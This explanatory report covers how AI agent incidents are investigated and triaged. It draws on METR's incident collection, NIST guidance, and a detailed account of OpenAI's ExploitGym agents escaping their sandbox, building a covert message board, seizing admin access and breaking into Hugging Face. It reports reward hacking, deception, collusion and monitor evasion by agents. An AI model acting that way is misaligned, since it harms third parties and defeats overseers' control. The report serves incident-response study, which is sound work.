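Employees of these companies could inspect the training data and the code, but an outsider usually sees only what the system did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators should look for and what information they need from developers. It covers AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own, and sorts the possible causes of incidents into three classes.

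- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions, or false information on a web page.
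- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

In one example, an agent with access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An investigator could start by asking whether the agent had more permissions than the task required, whether it misread the request, or whether its training rewarded doing more than users ask. Restricting the agent's permissions would protect this user, but a fault in the training could affect everyone who uses the model.

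To test such hypotheses, Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information. Activity logs should include everything the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation should include a record of what changed in each version, and in serious cases investigators may need access to the model itself. Tool information should cover what the tools allowed the agent to do and any errors they returned. An incident report could contain a redacted version of this information, while the developer keeps the full records for investigators.

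Those records may not last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Longer storage would help investigators but expose more private conversations to leaks and misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money, which seems a reasonable compromise.

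Their scheme also covers attacks. Data poisoning can be a system factor and prompt injection a contextual one, so an investigator can start using the scheme before knowing whether there was an attacker. The scheme has gaps, as its authors acknowledge. For instance, Anthropic's routing bug doesn't fit neatly under any of the four system factors.

### METR's proposal

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and misalignment is when a system acts against what its developers or users intend. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR wants developers to log misalignment incidents systematically and investigate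 the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the questions in two groups. Those about scope and character are:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
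- Did it try to deceive people, and did different copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

Those about the root cause are:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward the behaviour?
- Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably deal with the cause?

Investigators can't answer all of these from logs alone. Logs record what the agent did, but not what it would have done under other conditions, such as weaker safeguards. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, and interviews with staff, who will speak more freely if the company doesn't punish honest mistakes. They would use an AI classifier to search the training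 data and count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For even deeper investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Suppose an agent cheats on 20 percent of hard tasks, and a version retrained without one set of programming exercises cheats on 5 percent. The exercises probably caused most of the cheating, and something else caused the rest. If the retrained version still cheats on 20 percent, either the exercises had no effect or other data caused the same behavior.

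Such tests are expensive for a large model, and a smaller substitute may behave differently. Training also involves chance, so a single retrained copy is weak evidence. Causes can combine too. OpenAI believes that several changes together made GPT-4o sycophantic, so an investigator who removed them one at a time might misjudge the effect of each. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner.

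METR's questions are mostly about the model, so an investigation could neglect the people around it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an expert named Mitchell objects that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible, such as putting agents built for hacking in a flawed or permissive environment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that the model matters too, because agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Both are probably right. An investigator should ask both why the agent took the route and who left it open, and the staff interviews that METR wants would help answer the second question.

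### Forty-four incidents

METR has already collected incidents that deserve this kind of inquiry, in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

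METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR left out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

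In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent did both. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of the findings, reports that one agent created a fake screenshot. Much of the behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

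The 44 incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR didn't draw them at random from a known number of tasks. METR's tests do provide a rate, with cheating in 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks. The sample also can't be used to rank companies, because the public cases include only what companies chose to publish. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

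METR also found that none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up in the collection. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat their logging tools as security-critical. An investigator of a spontaneous failure can't always assume that the records are accurate, even if no human has altered them.

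### Trade secrets and uncertain causes

Outsiders can study a developer's secret training methods without publishing them, so this much openness need not reveal those methods to competitors. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. Anthropic and OpenAI have also chosen to publish a fair amount about their own faults, including details of rewards and server software.

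Published causes could also help people who want to misuse a system. If an organised group learns that thumbs-up ratings can make a model more flattering, it might try to steer a model by rating its answers. Ezell and colleagues list poisoned feedback among possible causes. Details of weak safeguards could also be misused. In October 2026 METR reported that two researchers had found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. As with jailbreaks, a developer can keep the working details private and still publish the type of failure and the result of the repair.

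Investigators may never find the cause of a failure. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the program that monitors the agent. The agent could be scheming against its developers, or it could be confused or have made a mistake. The right repair depends on the cause, but the faulty code may look the same in each case.

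During a security test in January 2026 that had internet access by mistake, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a machine belonging to an outside organisation. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic found that in only 1 percent of the blocks of its written reasoning had the model considered that its target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, the model said in 79 percent of its answers that the target had been built for the exercise, and in the other 21 percent that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

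Both results suggest confusion, but neither is conclusive. A model's later answers may not reveal what drove its earlier actions, and Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes as it works doesn't always reflect its actual reasoning. Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" to varying degrees across this and three earlier incidents. Those terms describe the models' behavior but don't explain what in their training caused it.

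Investigators can do useful work without a complete explanation. They can recreate the situation many times before and after a proposed repair to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. They can also say how confident they are in each possible cause. If the behaviour persists, the developer has grounds to keep the system away from tasks where it could do serious harm.

### When a company investigates itself

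A company that investigates itself decides which questions to ask. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o explains in detail why the launch process missed the problem, but it doesn't estimate how many people received harmful advice or describe what happened to them. A company may also overlook evidence. Anthropic's first search for attacks during its tests covered 141,006 sessions but missed a set of them, so the January incident wasn't discovered until August.

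Outside investigators can still depend on the companies they investigate. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It let companies leave the project without public notice, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The terms of an inquiry can also exclude important questions. The scope of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI excluded both earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation, according to METR's text as reposted by beSpacific (2026).

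Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted a later METR review of part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this one review, but veto power can make reviewers more cautious even if the company never uses it.

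In September 2026 Anthropic announced a broader METR investigation of its four incidents. The investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR is to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This gives it much of the access it asked for in July, including a chance to find relevant sessions that Anthropic hasn't thought to look for.

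## How is a new incident sorted when the cause is unknown?

METR already knew that Claude models had carried out the attacks when it began to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, but on the first day of an incident, responders often know only that something has gone wrong. If a company's AI agent appears to have deleted customer records, the agent may have misunderstood its task or followed instructions that an attacker hid in an email, or an intruder may have used the agent's login. The company still has to decide within hours whom to call, what to switch off and what to save.

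### NIST's two categories

Raunak and Cihon define their two categories by whether the AI system is the object or the subject of the incident. The system is the object in "AI under attack", where an adversary compromises its security, and the subject in "misuse or malfunction", where its use or failure causes harm.

For attacks, they borrow a definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies. The definition covers any event that, "without lawful authority", harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. The examples include model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, and tampering with software or hardware before it reaches the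 developer.

The working definition of the other category is an incident in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm. Examples include help with a bioweapon, reward hacking and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might count only some harms, such as those to national security and public safety. That would leave out many ordinary failures, probably including Anthropic's routing bug. NIST planned a workstream for each category, one to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and one to write recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

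The clinic whose chatbot showed patients each other's test results doesn't fit either category well. The leak broke confidentiality, so it matches the wording of the JCDC definition. But Raunak and Cihon describe that category as adversarial compromise, and nobody attacked the clinic. They describe the other category as harm "aside from compromise of security properties", which seems to exclude the leak too.

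McGregor runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), he separates misuse from malfunction by sorting incidents into three groups: security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, which is intentional harm; and accidents, which are unintentional. But he counts misuse as a security incident if a hosted model answers a request that it is supposed to refuse. The same request for weapons advice could therefore be a security incident at one developer and misuse at another that never added a safeguard.

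Nelson distinguishes three roles for AI in an incident: victim, deceiver (for instance, by writing more convincing scam emails) and force multiplier, which speeds up the work of an attacker or a defender. Only the victim role meets the JCDC definition. If criminals trick a bank's staff with emails written by a chatbot, the cyberattack is on the bank, not the chatbot, and the bank can respond much as it would if a person had written the emails.

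The hardest case to sort into the two categories is an agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The break-in is a malfunction for the agent's owner and an intrusion for the victim, who may be unable to tell from the logs whether a person was directing the agent.

### What US agencies have published since

NIST, NSA and CISA addressed this case in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, means AI here. An executive order required US agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

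The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, the agencies treat its action as instructed. They define a control incident by its cause, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by what it harms, such as a computer system or data. An agent can cause both at once. These definitions work better than the May categories when an agent attacks someone else, because the owner and the victim can each describe their side of the event.

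The definition doesn't help much on the first day, though. According to the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Responders can't know that until they rule out hidden instructions, so they would have to finish part of the investigation before applying the label.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices does ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties, and another asks them to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the agencies wrote mainly for those who run the agents. A victim should start a normal security response without waiting to learn whether the intruder was a person. The agent's owner should quickly tell the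 victim what the agent accessed, since the victim may otherwise spend weeks looking for a human attacker.

On 2 November NIST published its findings from the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The agency still plans to update SP 800-61, its main incident response guidance. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This keeps the split from May, and responders are more certain to get new guidance on attacks than on failures without an attacker.

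### Guidance from industry

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from a project of the standards body OASIS, starts with a broad list of incidents that includes bias and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world comes to differ from its training data. But the more detailed chapter sorts incidents by "attack vector and impact area". One entry is "Rogue Agentic AI", and its example is an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks".

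The triage instructions require responders to confirm that they have a security incident and then classify it using the attack categories in that chapter. The next investigation steps include looking for malicious prompts and identifying the actor, both of which would waste time in the curtain incident. The framework recommends preparing playbooks for bias and drift, but all six of its sample playbooks and all five of its case studies cover attacks.

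The Coalition for Secure AI's advice on learning from incidents is better. It recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, focused on improving the system rather than on blame. Reviewers should consider design flaws, operational failures and new attack techniques as possible causes. But by then the team may have already directed its effort, and chosen which evidence to save, on the assumption that there was an attacker.

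Microsoft takes a more flexible approach in a post on its security blog. It warns that if a company's classification system has no category for a new kind of harm, staff will file the incident under "other" and lose useful information. It also says harmful behaviour may result from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's situation and documents the model retrieved. Investigators may narrow down these factors without finding a single defect, and Microsoft wants a response process that can continue despite that uncertainty.

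Microsoft's approach therefore suits the GPT-4o update, in which several changes probably combined to make the model flatter people. But the post doesn't explain how to tell an attack from a malfunction. It also gives no results from incidents where Microsoft used the approach, so its advice rests on the company's experience rather than evidence others can check.

### Five questions for the first day

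A single label such as "attack" or "malfunction" answers several questions at once, often before anyone has evidence for all of them. It's better for a triage team to ask them separately and to accept "we don't know" as an answer:

1. Is harm continuing?
2. Did anyone intend it?
3. Could the system have done it unprompted?
4. Would publication help an opponent?
5. What evidence will disappear, and how soon?

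Only the questions about continuing harm and disappearing evidence need an immediate answer. If patients are still seeing each other's test results, the clinic should switch the chatbot off, whatever the cause. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan sets out what to do with the system during those weeks. A clinic could decide, for example, that its receptionists will answer patients' questions by phone.

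Switching off one machine may not be enough to stop an agent that has access to email, files and a payment system. Workshop participants suggested revoking the agent's credentials and limiting its permissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Containment can also do damage. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), mentions the choice between stopping an agent mid-task, restoring an older model, and cutting off a document store that other systems depend on.

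Published advice differs on whether to save evidence or contain the incident first. Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first, with measures in place within an hour, and to investigate in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. The right order depends on how much harm a delay would cause. If copying the logs takes two minutes, the clinic can usually do that first. If the chatbot is giving patients dangerous advice about their medicines, the clinic should turn it off immediately, even if some evidence is lost.

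Responders should save login records and network traffic in case there was an intruder. In case the system malfunctioned, they should also save the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, what the user wrote, what the model answered and which tools it used. They need the original answers because the model may respond differently to the same input next time. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns in the workshop abstracts that an investigation will fail if nobody captured the information needed to recreate the situation before the incident. Microsoft adds that privacy settings which limit logging also limit what investigators can learn, so companies should settle that conflict in advance. Under the October practices, organisations should also preserve the model itself and the environments in which it was trained and tested, as far as an investigation requires,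 according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Investigators can test whether the system could have caused the incident on its own by recreating the situation without any suspected attacker. They need to repeat the test many times. If an agent deletes files by mistake in one of every 100 runs, investigators who try 20 runs have an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Even if they see the mistake, they would know only that the agent can make it, and an attacker might still have caused the actual deletion.

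The questions about intent and unprompted behaviour need separate answers because both can be yes, as when an attacker deliberately triggers a fault that also occurs by accident.

Decisions about people should wait for evidence of intent. At the bank from the opening example, the logs would at first point to the employee whose login the intruder stole. The bank can block that login immediately, which contains the incident without lasting harm to the employee. But suspending or accusing the employee would punish a victim of the theft and discourage others from reporting odd activity on their own accounts. Microsoft recommends that companies never penalise staff for raising an alarm early, because an unnecessary alarm does little harm compared with the damage a late one can allow.

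### A threshold for secrecy

Disclosure should also wait, but not until the investigators are certain. A simple calculation, shown below with illustrative numbers, can help decide how much evidence is enough.

Let p be the probability that an adversary caused the incident. If there is an adversary, early openness costs 10, because the intruder learns of the investigation and hides. If there is no adversary, secrecy costs 2, because other clinics keep running the faulty software. Assume that the right choice costs nothing in either case. The expected loss from openness is then 10p, and the expected loss from secrecy is 2(1 − p). Secrecy is better when

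10p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/12, or about 0.17.

So even a modest suspicion of an attack can justify silence at first. If the clinic starts with p = 0.4, openness has an expected loss of 4 and secrecy has an expected loss of 1.2, so the clinic should stay quiet for now.

Its engineers then set up a copy of the service and have many test patients log in at the same moment. The copy mixes up their records, as the real chatbot did. Suppose this result is ten times more likely if there was no adversary. The odds of an adversary were 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Dividing them by ten gives 2 to 30, so p falls to 1/16, or about 0.06. Openness now has an expected loss of about 0.6 and secrecy about 1.9, so the clinic should publish.

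Weaker evidence might not change the decision. Suppose a search for known indicators of compromise finds nothing when there is no intruder, but also finds nothing in 60 percent of real intrusions. An empty search would then lower p only from 0.4 to about 0.29, which is still above the threshold. The clinic should spend its first day trying to reproduce the fault rather than running a series of searches.

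The threshold also depends on the losses. If hundreds of clinics run the same software, the loss from secrecy might be 10 instead of 2, and the threshold would rise to 0.5. The clinic should then publish even at p = 0.4.

The starting value of p is hard to choose. Brennen reports that 95 percent of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker. A clinic that took p = 0.05 from this figure would publish immediately. But these cases come from public media, which seldom cover attacks that companies keep quiet, and they predate ChatGPT. A team that has just seen a strange login also has a reason to start higher. The figure is more useful as a warning that security teams may overestimate p when an AI system misbehaves, because most of their other work involves attacks.

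The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The clinic can disclose part of what it knows. It could tell patients that some of them saw other people's results, that the chatbot is off and that it doesn't yet know why. It could give the technical details privately to other clinics. Microsoft similarly advises companies to separate what they know from what they suspect.
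- Losses change over time. Secrecy costs more each week that others run the faulty software, while its value falls once the clinic has locked an intruder out.
- Secrecy has a cost even when there is an adversary, because other victims can't search for the same intruder.
- The law may require the clinic to inform patients or a regulator by a fixed date.
- The organisation that estimates the losses has an interest in the result. Openness may embarrass the clinic, while much of the harm from secrecy falls on other people.

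The last point is the most worrying, because a company could justify almost any silence by estimating a large enough loss from disclosure. It should write down its estimates on the first day, when it knows less about which answer will suit it. The partial announcement to patients needs no such estimate, since a thief stealing records through the chatbot would notice that the chatbot was off anyway.

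### Why the first label sticks

The first label can outlast the evidence for it because it affects who works on the incident. If the clinic calls its leak a breach, it will probably bring in security specialists, who will look for an intruder. The engineers who know the session software may hear about the leak later or not at all. The label also affects what lawyers do. The Coalition for Secure AI's example division of duties makes the legal department accountable for what the company tells outsiders. Lawyers who believe a criminal investigation may follow have good reasons to restrict information, and the engineers may then be unable to ask other clinics whether they have seen the same fault.

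The most lasting effect may be on the evidence. A team looking for an intruder will save network logs but may let the records of the model's behaviour expire. Anyone who later suspects a malfunction will then find little evidence of one, and the first label will look better founded than it is. The opposite mistake is just as harmful. If the clinic treats a real break-in as a bug, its engineers may reinstall the software and destroy the intruder's traces.

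A company may also have a financial reason to keep calling an incident an attack for as long as the evidence allows. McGregor observes that accident records help companies improve their products but also expose them to liability claims, whereas cooperation on security is commercially simpler. Short reporting deadlines can add to the problem, because a company that has told a regulator it was attacked may be reluctant to correct the statement. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

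Scheduled reviews would make it easier to change the label. The clinic could have someone who didn't choose the label lead a review after one day, three days and two weeks. The reviewer would ask what evidence the team has for each explanation, what it has not yet looked for, and which records are about to expire. Any report to a regulator could describe the cause as provisional and give the date of the next review.

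For a serious incident, it is better to have one team look for an adversary while another tries to reproduce the failure without one, both using the same saved evidence. The second team can work quietly at first to avoid alerting a possible intruder. Two teams need more staff, and a small clinic may have only one engineer who understands the system. The clinic could ask its software supplier to try to reproduce the fault while its own staff check the logins.

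## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, spent several days investigating the same break-in without knowing it. Hugging Face was looking for an attacker, but no person had ordered the attack. OpenAI's security staff had dealt with misbehaving agents on and off for weeks, but didn't connect them with an intrusion at another company.

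The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

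### Warnings before the break-in

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and attempted to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but on 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, used the same service to leave a note asking for the file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

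The security staff had their own warning a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so suspicious traffic from it looked like part of the test. If responders had traced the same traffic to an unknown outsider, they would probably have contained it at once.

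On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. Responders who investigated the next day found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they also blocked the weak points they had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker. This was a quick and competent security response. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents reached the internet again.

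The agents also built a new message board on 8 July, although OpenAI had replaced the service with a copy that contained none of the old messages. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training during the weeks when the first board and the internet access were available. Replacing the service therefore did not remove the model's habits. The responders had fixed the service without finding out why agents kept looking for a way out of it.

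Someone who compared the May notes with the July outage might have seen a pattern, though it is much easier to see afterwards, because the agents in both May cases had tasks they could not complete with what they had been given. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the board or grasp what the messages meant. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

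### Hugging Face looks for an attacker

Accounts of the incident give different durations because they count different things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or about four and a half days. For the first two of those days, the agents were working through other organisations' systems. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, so the intrusion itself lasted about two and a half days.

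The agents got in by combining credentials that users had left exposed online with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software. They reached several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through an AI system that sorts security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

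Three days later, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had correctly worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, and that the system seemed to be built on software for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested that the attacker might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight model without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

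Both suggestions were that someone had aimed the agents at Hugging Face, when in fact they had escaped from a test at another company. The mistake did little damage, because Hugging Face had to lock out the agents and replace the credentials whoever was behind them. Hugging Face also avoided keeping quiet for too long, a bad habit of security teams. By 16 July the agents no longer had access, so disclosing the incident gave away little and let customers check their own accounts.

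### Matching credentials

OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the contact under 16 July.

In hindsight, Hugging Face's description closely matched a swarm of agents that OpenAI had built for security research and was running from many short-lived test environments. OpenAI does not describe any attempt at that stage to check whether its own agents were responsible. A company that tests hacking agents should probably check this whenever it hears of an autonomous attack, since doing so would take a few searches of its own logs.

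OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face through a separate alert. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged odd activity by agents that had gained control of part of the company's own cloud systems. Some of them had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. While examining files that agents had stored with an outside service, they found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked.

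Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These were ordinary indicators of compromise, and the two companies identified the source of the attack within a day of comparing them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI then had to contain the agents in its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

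By then the police report concerned an identified company, OpenAI. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US was not charging OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compared the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

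### What the logs showed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. In remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company says that reconstructing them by hand would have been impractical because thousands of failed attempts hid the few that succeeded. Its responders used AI systems to rebuild the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from distractions. The work took hours, where they would have expected it to take days.

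Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to process the large amounts of real attack material that the work involved. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

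METR had similar trouble when it began to study the incident. OpenAI's safeguards interfered with its analysis until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards. METR could ask for this access because it was working inside OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face needed help during the incident from companies that had no quick way to confirm who was asking.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, and says that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Keeping a model ready is good advice for a company with powerful computers, but many small organisations could not run one. AI providers could help them by giving incident responders access to models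 with fewer restrictions, but would have to verify the responders in advance, since an attacker can also claim to be handling an emergency.

According to SANS, most of the security lessons are old. Organisations should isolate systems that run untrusted code, limit what each credential can do, and monitor the accounts that software uses. Those measures would also help against a human intruder. On this evidence, a victim can treat an intrusion by agents much like any other, if it can keep up with the agents' speed.

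Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its systems, but contained little about why. The agents' written reasoning was at OpenAI.

### Impossible tasks and learned habits

OpenAI's explanation begins with the ExploitGym benchmark. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent), yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

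According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share of the tasks, about 30 to 40 percent, cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's figure may be lower because it leaves out tasks that a model solved another way.

Impossible tasks may not be the only reason agents turned to the board, despite the 93 percent figure. Agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part. Some agents in the test had a far larger allowance than any customer gets. An impossible task and several days to work on it were probably worse together than either was alone.

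Training had also taught the research model that looking for another way could earn a reward. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it had far more control over the computer than it needed, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. In another exercise, an agent told to recreate a piece of software copied the hidden original and was rewarded. Both are cases of reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on.

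The message board has a similar history. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training found unofficial ways to exchange messages when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced that too. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but the rate of the more serious kind, in which agents shared data they should not have, rose sharply.

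Ezell and colleagues would call the rewards a system factor and the impossible tasks a contextual one. OpenAI has some evidence that context matters a great deal. It built a test of how often agents attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and in preliminary experiments the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the same instructions and software as customers' agents. The evidence on training is weaker. OpenAI shows that the bad habits grew during training, which fits its explanation, but it doesn't report removing the faulty rewards and retraining the model.

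### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. This was reasonable, since the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. OpenAI's report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, could read the agents' reasoning and came to a different conclusion. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

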